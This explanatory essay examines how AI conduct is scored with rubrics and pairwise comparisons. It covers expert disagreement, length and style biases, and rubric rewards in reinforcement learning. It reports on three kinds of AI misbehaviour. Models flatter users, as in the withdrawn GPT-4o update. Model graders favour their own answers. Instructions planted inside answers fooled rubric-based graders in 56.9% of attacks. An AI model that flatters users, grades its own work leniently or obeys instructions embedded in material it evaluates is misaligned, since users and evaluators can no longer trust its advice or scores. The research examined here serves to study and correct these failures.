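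The 44% figure depends heavily on which model is the judge. Zhu and Lazar compared three models as judges on a sample of 100 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 was the strictest. All three agreed that only 23.8% of the human-written criteria broke the rule. GPT-5.4 also failed about 31% of the model-written criteria. Even so, all three judges passed a smaller share of the experts' criteria than of any model's, so the experts probably broke their own rule more often.

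The rewriting probably overcorrected and made the criteria too broad. In a dilemma about refusing medication, one original criterion required the response to explain that refusing leaves the therapist "with an unclear path forward". That was too narrow. The new version requires the response to address the practical implications of declining medication, including its effects on treatment options and future care, which almost any competent reply would do.

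The scores suggest that this happened often. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models separately on the criteria they had rewritten and the ones they had left unchanged. The models met about 87% of the unchanged criteria, which had already passed the test for generality. They met 52% to 59% of the rewritten criteria before the changes and 94% to 97% afterwards. If the rewritten criteria were only as general as the unchanged ones, scores of around 87% would be more likely.

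After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A rubric can be fair to every line of argument and still reveal little about which argument is better. Popham complained that some classroom criteria were too general to explain what makes work good, and the same complaint applies here.

### What the dispute shows about rubrics and about models

Rewording less than half of the criteria raised the average score by 18.4 points, more than the 11.7 points that had separated the best of the 13 models from the worst. A low absolute score on contested conduct therefore means little unless the reader knows how demanding the criteria are.

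Scores also depend on which text the grader reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 when Chiu and colleagues graded its thinking, which they had only in summary, and 75.1 when Zhu and Lazar graded its open answers against the human rubrics.

Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison on the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad. The experts' arguments provide a rough comparison. Trained philosophers who were trying to write high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, below nearly all the open answers in Zhu and Lazar's study. So the models' scores are not good evidence that they reason worse than philosophers. Nor are they good evidence that models reason better, because the experts had only about 500 words and a longer answer can cover more.

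The models can evidently identify many of the considerations that experts think relevant, but it is unclear whether they weigh them well. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can provide a reasonable analysis, though they acknowledge that rubrics do not test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasoning. Capturing the points in a rubric is even weaker evidence of good judgement, since a three-billion-parameter model can do it.

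This exchange is the best available evidence that rubrics make value judgements contestable. Zhu and Lazar could explain what was wrong with particular criteria, propose replacements and measure the effect, and others can scrutinise their replacements in the same way. But Zhu and Lazar could do this for only half the benchmark, because Chiu and colleagues are keeping the other 500 dilemmas private to prevent models from being trained on them.

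### When physicians disagree

Experts can also disagree about whether a response meets a criterion they have all accepted. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. The rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for those about seeking more context.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. They divided the variance in the met and not-met verdicts according to its source:

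| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician was marking | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the case-level residual) | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them were consistently strict or lenient, but they may still have had different values. A physician who is strict about urgency and lenient about hedging could have an average pass rate, and the pattern would be counted in the residual. The readers of college essays whom Diederich and colleagues studied in 1961 differed in this way. Some cared most about ideas, and others about style or mechanics.

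The residual also includes differences between responses, since some meet a criterion and others don't, and physicians may agree completely about which do. It therefore doesn't measure disagreement directly. Two physicians marking the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. On this estimate, about 60% of the total variance comes from physicians giving different verdicts on the same case.

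Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether value-laden wording causes disagreement. They had three models classify the parts of each criterion as factual, procedural or normative. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with a higher share of normative parts, but a statistical model that combined this share with the criterion's word count and the response's length explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

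The test does not establish that values hardly matter, because it had only 34 criteria, about 70% of their parts were normative, and the three models agreed only moderately about which parts those were. Physicians can also agree that a response should ask for context but disagree about whether a particular response asked enough. That disagreement may be about values, such as how much to burden a worried patient with questions, even though it has nothing to do with the criterion's wording.

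Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for a conversation with no uncertainty. When medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were almost unchanged, at 1.01 times. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variance, but evaluators can address it by adding the missing details to their test conversations.

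The result for medical uncertainty may reflect that physicians know which questions medicine has not settled and agree that a response should acknowledge when a question is unsettled. If so, people who disagree about what to tell the dying father might still agree about whether an answer described both options honestly. Rubrics may work best on contested questions when they score that kind of conduct without scoring the conclusion a response reaches.

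### The argument for comparison

One argument for comparison is that we can often tell that someone has handled a situation well without being able to explain why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Aristotelian virtue ethics, one of the moral theories that Chiu and colleagues defined for their experts, treats practical wisdom as central. This is the capacity to discern what is morally relevant in a particular situation. If good conduct depends on that capacity, nobody can write a complete list of criteria beforehand. Someone who compares two whole answers can respond to whatever matters in the case at hand, including how the considerations fit together.

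*JudgmentBench* provides some support, since lawyers' pairwise comparisons detected differences that the rubrics missed. But when the researchers reversed which document was longer, the same method mostly favored the longer one. A comparison reflects whatever influenced the grader, including habits the grader would not endorse.

Comparison also hides whose values decided the result. A rubric has to state that honesty counts for more than comfort, whereas an evaluator using comparison can produce the same outcome by choosing the graders. A panel of journalists might prefer the frank answer and a panel of hospice nurses the protective one, but the published ranking would list only the models and their scores.

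Asking graders for their reasons makes pairwise comparison easier to inspect. But if people judge conduct by tacit knowledge, the reasons they give will be incomplete or possibly wrong. Anyone who defends comparisons by appealing to tacit knowledge therefore can't expect written reasons to make the comparisons fully transparent.

### What pooling hides

Combining graders' verdicts into one score hides whether the graders disagree with each other or are each torn. Suppose 60% of graders always prefer a frank answer and 40% always prefer a protective one. The Bradley–Terry gap between the answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is about 70 points on the Elo scale. The gap would be the same if every grader were torn and preferred the frank answer 60% of the time.

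In the first situation, the assistant will give advice that 40% of people firmly reject, so a developer might look for a third answer or adapt the advice to the person asking. In the second, nobody has a firm view, so either answer would be acceptable.

A 60–40 split between two responses can arise because graders have fixed but different preferences, or because each grader is torn and picks the more popular response 60% of the time. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking the same graders to judge the pair twice, but not by adding more graders who each judge it once. Graders with fixed preferences would repeat their verdict every time, whereas torn graders would repeat it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), assuming that their two verdicts are independent. The evaluator also has to record who gave each verdict, because a list of only winners and losers doesn't show whether a grader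 repeated a verdict.

A third answer creates a further problem. Suppose it advises the daughter not to raise the subject but to tell the truth if her father asks. The 60% rank the frank answer first, this compromise second and the protective answer last. The other 40% rank the compromise first, the protective answer second and the frank answer last.

| Answer | Wins against frank | Wins against compromise | Wins against protective | Total |
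|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Protective | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.4 |

If graders compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, so the compromise comes first. The model predicts that the compromise beats the frank answer about 58% of the time, but it wins 40%. The frank answer would come first if the protective answer were not in the pool.

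Ranking by total wins in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that tends to favour options few people put last. Arguably, a developer should want this from an assistant that serves everyone. Majority rule would choose the frank answer, which is arguably fairer to the 60%. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement, which the evaluator makes, perhaps unknowingly, by fitting the model.

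No alternative avoids the difficulty altogether. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once: it works whatever rankings people have, respects unanimous preferences, doesn't let one person dictate the result, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. The Bradley–Terry ranking breaks the last condition here, since the protective answer affects the order of the other two.

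Rubrics can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the rubric's writers give +3 to the criterion "advises telling the father the truth unprompted", and half give it −3. The average is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about, so the criterion doesn't affect the score. Removing criteria that assume controversial claims, as the reviewers of *MoReBench* did, has a similar effect. They explained these removals in comments, so a record of the disputes may exist, but the final scores don't reflect them.

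### Keeping disagreement visible

An evaluator who wants to preserve the disagreement can write a separate rubric for each point of view. Chiu and colleagues did this for moral theories in *MoReBench-Theory*, a companion set of 150 dilemmas. Experts wrote rubrics for 30 dilemmas under each of five theories: Kant's ethics of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the social-contract theories of T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier. The models were told which theory to apply.

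Average scores were 65.9 on the Kantian rubrics and 64.8 on the utilitarian ones, but 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on Gauthier's theory. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two scored higher because they are more common in academic writing or because training on human preferences favours them. The gaps could also mean that some rubrics were harder than others, a serious possibility given how much the wording affected scores in the main benchmark.

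Few users reason from a single theory, so separate rubrics for groups with different priorities may be more practical. Here are invented scores for the answers about the dying father and for a fourth answer that describes both sides and gives no advice.

| Answer | Rubric of people who put honesty first | Rubric of people who put comfort first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
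| Protective | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Compromise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| No advice | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Three very different answers have the same average. Both columns together show that two of them divide people and the third leaves everyone mildly satisfied. A developer could choose the answer with the highest average or the one with the highest minimum score. Both rules select the compromise here, but they will often select different answers.

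Evaluators can also keep the individual verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas could study disagreement among physicians only because HealthBench's data contain each physician's verdict. They cite Basile and colleagues, who argue that evaluation should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. A rubric evaluation could report that 60% of graders considered a criterion met, which is more informative than a majority verdict of "met". For pairwise comparisons, the judge lenses that Chang and colleagues fit in EigenBench similarly represent disagreement among judges.

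All these methods require the evaluator to decide whose disagreement counts. Some people would prefer Response A because they believe that antidepressants never help anyone. Giving them their own rubric would treat a factual mistake as a difference in values, while leaving them out would mean judging their view unreasonable. The evaluator can't make that decision from a record of preferences alone, because people who firmly hold a mistaken belief produce the same pattern of votes as people who differ in their values.

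## Length, formatting, flattery and other surface features

Two graders who agree on what good conduct is can still score a response differently because its length or confident tone impressed one of them. Such surface features affect pairwise comparisons and rubric grading in different ways.

In a comparison, any visible difference can change the verdict, especially when the responses are close in quality. For example, if being longer adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a grader chooses a response, the longer of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the shorter response is clearly better, with a quality advantage of 2 in log-odds, its win rate falls only from 88% to 83%.

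A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, which *MoReBench* gives as the reason wordier models tend to score higher on benchmarks such as HealthBench. Its own results, before correction for length, may show the same effect. The largest model didn't score highest in any of the five model families, and the researchers suspect that smaller models earn points by writing out more of their reasoning. A longer answer can also lose points through negative criteria, as probably happened when GPT-5.4 graded legal documents. Tone is likely to affect the score only if a criterion mentions it or a lenient grader mistakes a confident manner for substance.

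People are also swayed by appearances. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

### Making a losing answer sound better

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily a change of style alters a verdict. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions answered by six now-old models. Four open-weight models served as graders. Each grader first judged a pair of answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer, with instructions to change only the tone and keep any factual errors, and the grader judged the pair again. The researchers counted a flip whenever the rewritten answer won.

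They did this with pairwise comparisons and with absolute scores, for which the grader rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the other. The table shows the average share of verdicts that flipped.

| Change to the losing answer | Comparisons | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More complex and wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and supportive | 34.9% | 9.7% |

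A second experiment helps explain the difference. It used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check, so the researchers knew when two responses had followed them equally well. The graders were told to judge only the formatting instructions and to ignore length. They gave equally compliant responses the same absolute score 85% to 93% of the time, but still declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A grader that rarely declares ties has to choose on some other basis, and style is an easy one.

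Absolute scores might be less affected by style only because they are too coarse to register small differences. To test this, the researchers paired a response that followed every instruction with one that broke one, two or three of them. Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison both generally identified the better response. When the researchers rewrote the worse response to sound assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, particularly if that response broke only one or two instructions, while absolute scoring remained accurate. Coarseness therefore doesn't fully explain why style affects absolute scores less, at least when the faults are as plain as a missing keyword.

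The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of any particular style. Three quite different changes produced almost the same flip rate, which suggests that some flips came from the rewriting itself. Since o3-mini writes better than most of the models that produced the original answers, it may have made them clearer. Comparing the styled answers with neutral rewrites of the same answers would show how much of the effect comes from style.

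The experiment compared relative grading with absolute scores from 1 to 7. Each absolute score was a holistic judgement, so the results do not show how an itemised rubric would perform.

Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of a leaderboard's three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated every model's Elo score. The three models climbed sharply under pairwise comparison, while the changes were smaller under absolute scoring.

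### When the worse answer looks better

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on itemised criteria from 1,147 pairs of responses that were hard to judge, often because the worse response looked better. The worse response might be more neatly formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long. Other pairs had complicated prompts or faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer.

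Without rubrics, graders' accuracy in choosing the better response was mostly 40% to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers selected pairs likely to mislead a grader, so these figures don't show how often graders go wrong on ordinary responses. Graders that wrote their own criteria first were about 58% accurate. Using criteria written by people instead of models raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points.

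People wrote these criteria from the prompt without seeing either response, so a polished answer could not influence them. The model-written criteria often missed requirements that the prompt implied but did not state. Many important requirements for conduct are implied. For example, the user who stopped taking an antidepressant needed a warning about withdrawal but never asked for one.

### Position, length and spelling

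Jahan and colleagues tested three model graders on a sample from *LFQA-HP-1M*, their collection of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. Swapping the order of the answers raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.5 percentage points and lowered Gemini-2.5's by 2.0 and Llama-4's by 1.7.

Position may matter more than these small changes suggest. If a grader always picked the first answer in close cases, swapping the order would correct some of its verdicts and make others wrong, and the two effects could cancel out. The share of individual verdicts that change is a better measure. When Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers for two sets of instructions, over half of GPT-4o's verdicts changed.

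To test for a preference for length, the researchers looked at the pairs on which a grader disagreed with people.

| Grader | Disagreements | Grader chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 419 | 59% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 432 | 57% |
| Llama-4 | 431 | 54% |

The researchers describe GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 as biased towards length and Llama-4 as nearly balanced. But the percentages also depend on how often people preferred the shorter answer. If they did so in 59% of all pairs, a grader whose mistakes had nothing to do with length would also produce GPT-4o's 59%.

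Surface features may also explain some of the cycles in these graders' preferences, if a grader prefers one answer for its length, another for its tone and a third for its layout. Asking a narrower question may reduce these cycles. When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to judge only how well responses followed instructions, instead of their overall quality, the rate of intransitive preferences fell from 10.8% to 8.5% for the smaller model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the larger.

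Spelling also affected the graders. Small changes to the letters in important words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10%, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it by about 3%. An evaluator who compares people's advice with a model's should therefore correct typos first, unless spelling is part of what is being scored.

Jahan and colleagues also built a simple alternative. They scored each answer on nine criteria, including completeness, coherence and factuality, and fitted a formula that predicts people's preferences from the differences in these scores. It matched people's preferences 68.3% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69.4%. They say position and length do not bias the formula. This is plausible for position, because a program scores each answer before comparing them. It is less certain for length, because a model scores completeness, the criterion with the second-largest weight,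 and may score longer answers higher.

### Graders that favour their own answers

A model grader may recognise its own style and reward it. This might seem unlikely when the grader only has to mark each criterion as met or not met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models and found that it still happens. They measured how often a grader wrongly passed an answer on a criterion that the answer failed, and calculated

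self-preference ratio = (error rate on the grader's own answers) ÷ (error rate on unrelated models' answers)

If a grader wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the grader is lenient to all models.

The researchers used three benchmarks. A program can check every criterion on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, and on LiveCodeBench, which tests computer code. On HealthBench, the reference was the majority verdict of five models. The table shows half of the graders.

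| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Self-preference is common, but some graders judged their own answers more harshly than those of other models. GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares two small error rates, because 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. GPT-5 also writes good code, which could make the remaining mistakes in that code harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, its ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and to zero in the easiest group.

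On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 too high relative to the reference, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high, after allowing for each grader's general leniency. Either error could change a ranking of similar models. The reference consists of model verdicts, so it may share the graders' biases. When the researchers removed the grader's own family from the reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

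Self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading, though the researchers tested only open-weight models in both formats. They suggest that a grader can recognise its own answer more easily when it sees a rival's beside it. Self-preference was about as strong with a single overall score as with a rubric, so the rubric's advantage may come from judging one answer at a time rather than from scoring separate criteria.

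On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for negative criteria and for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and it grew with the length of the answer. A model that grades itself may therefore be most lenient on the criteria that penalise bad conduct, which makes self-preference more worrying for scoring conduct than for scoring accuracy.

A panel of graders from different companies reduces self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a five-model panel lowered the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2, but some self-preference remained, partly because the panel's members made some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning before a verdict did not reduce self-preference.

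### Instructions inside the answer

An answer can also contain instructions addressed to the grader. Nagl reports that such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average across rubric-based graders, a figure from a June 2026 study of automatic grading systems by Hang Li and colleagues. Individual graders may differ widely from this average, but the result shows that written criteria alone do not protect a grader from deliberate manipulation.

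Pairwise comparison may sometimes be safer. Nagl cites another study in which it resisted certain adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring did. Tripathi and colleagues found the reverse for style, so neither format is more robust against everything.

### Flattery

Flattery is the surface feature that matters most when scoring conduct, because an answer that agrees with a user's mistake has usually failed at honesty, care or both, while a padded answer can still be honest and careful. Users also often give flattering answers higher ratings.

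In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed preference data collected to train models and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one, and so did preference reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons to score single responses.

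Tripathi and colleagues did not test this kind of flattery. They told o3-mini to make its "sycophantic" rewrites polite, accommodating and encouraging but to keep the content the same, so a rewrite of Response B would still warn about withdrawal. Their result shows that a warm manner can win comparisons, but not how an answer that tells users what they want to hear fares under either format.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy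 in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

This is good evidence that approval is a risky reward, but it doesn't show that comparisons are worse than absolute judgements, because a thumbs-up is an absolute judgement of one response. OpenAI also blamed the combination of changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update. Judging holistically, the testers had noticed something that no written criterion covered, but without a measurement to support it, their impression didn't stop the release.

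### Whether a criterion against unearned praise is enough

The obvious remedy is to add a negative criterion, such as "praises the user's decision without good reason". A rubric has an advantage here because the grader must look for the fault even in a charming answer. The criterion would catch Response A if its penalty were too large for small merits to outweigh.

A response can flatter users without praising them, by telling them what they hope to hear. For example, it could tell a user that many people feel well after stopping an antidepressant, wish them luck and leave out the risk of withdrawal. To catch this, a rubric needs a positive criterion that requires the warning, and whoever writes it has to know which uncomfortable facts matter for each prompt.

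The grader also has to decide whether praise is unearned. Someone who has written a good essay deserves to be told so, and a grader who can't recognise a good essay can't tell whether praising it is flattery. A rubric that avoids this problem by penalising all praise will reward coldness. The rubric's author could balance a penalty for flattery with points for acknowledging what the user has done well.

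Even a good criterion can miss flattery when it is applied to a single response, because flattery often means changing the advice to suit the person asking. Suppose two users with the same medical history have stopped taking their tablets. One hopes to hear that this was right, and the other fears it was a mistake. If an assistant reassures the first and warns the second, a grader who reads only one of the answers may judge it kind or careful. The grader would have to compare both answers to see that the assistant is following the user's mood.

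An evaluator can test for flattery by writing two versions of each prompt that differ only in what the user wants to hear, then applying the same criteria to both answers. If the assistant warns about withdrawal in 90% of its answers to worried users and 50% of its answers to hopeful ones, the 40-point gap measures its flattery. Ordinary pairwise comparison can't measure this because the grader sees two answers to the same prompt, not how either model would answer the other version.

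### Swapping the order and adjusting for style

Running each comparison in both orders controls for position bias, because each response gets any advantage of coming first once. It doesn't control for length or flattery, which are part of the response in either order. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, graders saw every pair in both orders, and style still changed their verdicts.

Regression can correct for features that are easy to count. The evaluator adds a term for the feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

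log-odds that i beats j = zᵢ − zⱼ + β(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is the length of response i, and β measures how much extra length helps a response win. A program estimates β and the strengths together from many comparisons, and the evaluator ranks responses by strength alone. If Response A beats Response B 60% of the time, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If A's extra length adds 0.6 to those log-odds, removing that effect leaves −0.19, so A would win 45% of the time if the two responses were the same length.

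AlpacaEval uses a similar correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected results are therefore closer to users' preferences, but users may prefer answers that flatter them. Chatbot Arena has its own correction for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type.

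The weakness of regression is that β includes the effects of everything that tends to come with length. If longer answers more often contain a necessary warning, the correction takes away some of the credit for the warning. The method also needs enough pairs in which the better response is shorter. In *JudgmentBench*, the better document was nearly always longer, so regression could hardly have separated quality from length.

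Correcting for flattery would be even harder than correcting for length, because a program can count words but can't directly measure unearned agreement. A model could estimate how flattering each response is, but its mistakes would carry over into the correction.

### Dividing a rubric score by length

*MoReBench* corrects a model's average rubric score, s, by dividing by the average length of its responses, l, in characters:

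corrected score = s × 1,000 ÷ l

The researchers' reason for the correction is that people facing moral dilemmas have limited time, so a model should think efficiently as well as thoroughly. After the correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families, up from none.

The formula assumes that a model's score should rise in proportion to the length of its answers. A model that scores 60 with answers averaging 1,000 characters stays at 60, while one that scores 80 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 40. Even a perfect score of 100 would become 50 at that length. An assistant that makes its answers 50% longer to explain how to stop a drug safely would need a 50% higher raw score to keep the same adjusted score. This may be reasonable for private reasoning, but it is a poor standard for advice that people rely on.

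The length correction distorts scores even more when answers are very short. Under *MoReBench*'s scoring, even a refusal earns points for the negative criteria it avoids. A 25-character refusal to answer the antidepressant question would score 0.29, which the correction would raise to 11.4. Response B, which scores 0.79 with 500 characters, would get only 1.57 after correction. A model that refused everything could therefore top the corrected ranking.

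The evaluator could instead set a generous length limit and deduct points only from responses that exceed it. Short refusals would keep their low scores, and longer responses could include necessary detail, but someone would have to decide how much length each kind of question needs.

### Testing the grader directly

All these corrections adjust scores after surface features have influenced the grader. Nagl proposes testing the grader beforehand with altered versions of the same answer. Padding should not raise the score, a paraphrase that keeps the substance should not change it, and removing a decisive reason should lower it. The tests suit rubrics, and an evaluator could adapt them for pairwise comparisons by checking whether the grader prefers the altered version to the original.

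For conduct, the evaluator could add compliments to Response B and check that its score stays the same, then delete the warning about withdrawal and check that its score falls. A grader that fails either test needs clearer criteria or should be replaced. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because these tests show only that known attacks fail, a limit Nagl acknowledges in tests for manipulation.

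## Rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) writes responses, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and a training program adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. A grading mistake therefore changes how the model behaves, whereas on a benchmark it would only misstate how good the model is.

### How comparisons become a reward

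The older way to get a reward starts with people choosing between two responses. People can't judge every response a policy writes during training, so developers first train a second model, the preference reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt and one response and returns a number, which is the reward. *CDRRM* (2026) describes how developers train it on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, using rewards in place of strengths.

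Suppose the reward model scores Response B, which warns about withdrawal, at 1.2 and the flattering Response A at 0.8. It therefore predicts that people will choose B about 60% of the time. If the person who labelled this pair chose A, the training step raises A's reward and lowers B's. A reward model trained on many such choices will reward flattery, as Sharma and colleagues found.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between rewards. A reward of 1.2 therefore doesn't show that a response is good, just as a Bradley–Terry strength doesn't.

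Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model. It makes each chosen response more likely and each rejected one less likely.

### One training step with a rubric

With a rubric, a model grader can produce the reward without learning from comparisons first. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the grader marks each one against the criteria, and a formula turns the marks into a score. An algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each score with the others in the group:

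advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy samples four responses to the antidepressant question. Under the earlier rubric, a response earns 5 points for the warning, 3 for respecting the user's right to decide, and 2 for asking about the prescriber. None of the four endorses the user's decision, so none loses points.

| Sample | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
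|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the prescriber | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| 2 | Warns | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Respects the right to decide, asks about the prescriber | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Warns, respects the right to decide | 0.8 | 1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.18/4), or 0.212, so Sample 4's advantage is 0.3/0.212. GRPO makes the words of Sample 4 more likely and those of Sample 1 less likely. It limits how much one step can change these probabilities and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference model. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO does not need the additional network that PPO, an older algorithm, uses to estimate the expected reward.

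*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that rubric rewards are more informative than a reward model's single number because they preserve feedback on each aspect of quality. But in the step above, the policy still receives only one number per sample. Samples 2 and 3 get the same advantage, although only Sample 2 warns the user. The step also slightly discourages asking about the prescriber, although the rubric rewards it, because Sample 1 asks and Sample 4 doesn't. Such accidents should average out over many samples. The clearer benefit of a rubric is that people can read the standard and change it.

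GRPO also discards the rubric's absolute standard. Four worse samples with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 would get the same advantages as the four in the table. For the same reason, the HealthBench and min-normalised formulas give identical advantages unless scores are clipped. The samples still have to be graded on the same criteria, so *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) fixes each prompt's rubric before training begins.

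### Why tied scores teach nothing

If all four samples score 0.5, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Their scores then contribute nothing to the policy update, whether the samples are all excellent or all terrible.

Ties also occur when the samples differ in a way that no criterion covers. Suppose all four warn the user equally well, but one includes an invented statistic about relapse. All four get the same score, so training doesn't discourage the invention. This could happen often, since the sound and faulty answers tied in most of the pairs that Farrow and colleagues tested. Clipping negative scores to 0 creates further ties among the worst responses.

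Near ties cause the opposite problem. If three samples score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the 0.52 sample gets an advantage of 1.73, more than Sample 4 got for a much larger lead. The extra 0.02 might be a grading mistake. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation. The 0.52 sample then gets an advantage of 0.015, compared with 0.3 for Sample 4.

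### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science prompts. Other models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, and the rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

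The researchers tried both explicit aggregation, in which a formula combined the verdicts on each criterion, and implicit aggregation, in which the grader gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, with rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.082 | 30.3% |
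| Rating without criteria | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 0.316 | 37.8% |
| Four general criteria, explicit | 0.247 | 34.9% |
| Prompt-specific rubric, explicit | 0.298 | 30.3% |
| Prompt-specific rubric, implicit | 0.319 | 36.6% |

On HealthBench, the implicit rubric reward did 28% better than a rating without criteria. It barely beat a rating against the reference answer, as expected, since the rubrics were based on those answers. A rubric may therefore be most useful for giving the grader information it lacks.

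HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini apparently graded responses in both training and testing, so the policy could have raised its score by learning that grader's tendencies. GPQA avoids both problems because it has an answer key, but its results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage for rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that implicit aggregation did better because the grader could balance the criteria differently for each prompt. Their explicit weights were also crude, with 1.0 for every essential criterion, 0.7 for every important one and 0.3 for every optional one. With better weights, explicit aggregation might have done as well, and it would still be easier to inspect.

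In another experiment, removing the negative criteria did not lower the HealthBench score (0.384 without them and 0.372 with them). The researchers think this may be because models struggle to anticipate the mistakes that matter most. Conduct rubrics depend on negative criteria to penalise flattery or invented evidence, so a developer should probably have people write those criteria.

The researchers also found that prompt-specific criteria did much better than general ones, but *ARES* (2026) reports a more mixed result. With the same training data and GRPO set-up, a general rubric produced a higher HealthBench score than prompt-specific rubrics (46.0 against 41.5) but a lower score (45.7 against 54.9) on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Prompt-specific criteria may matter more when the user's request is specific.

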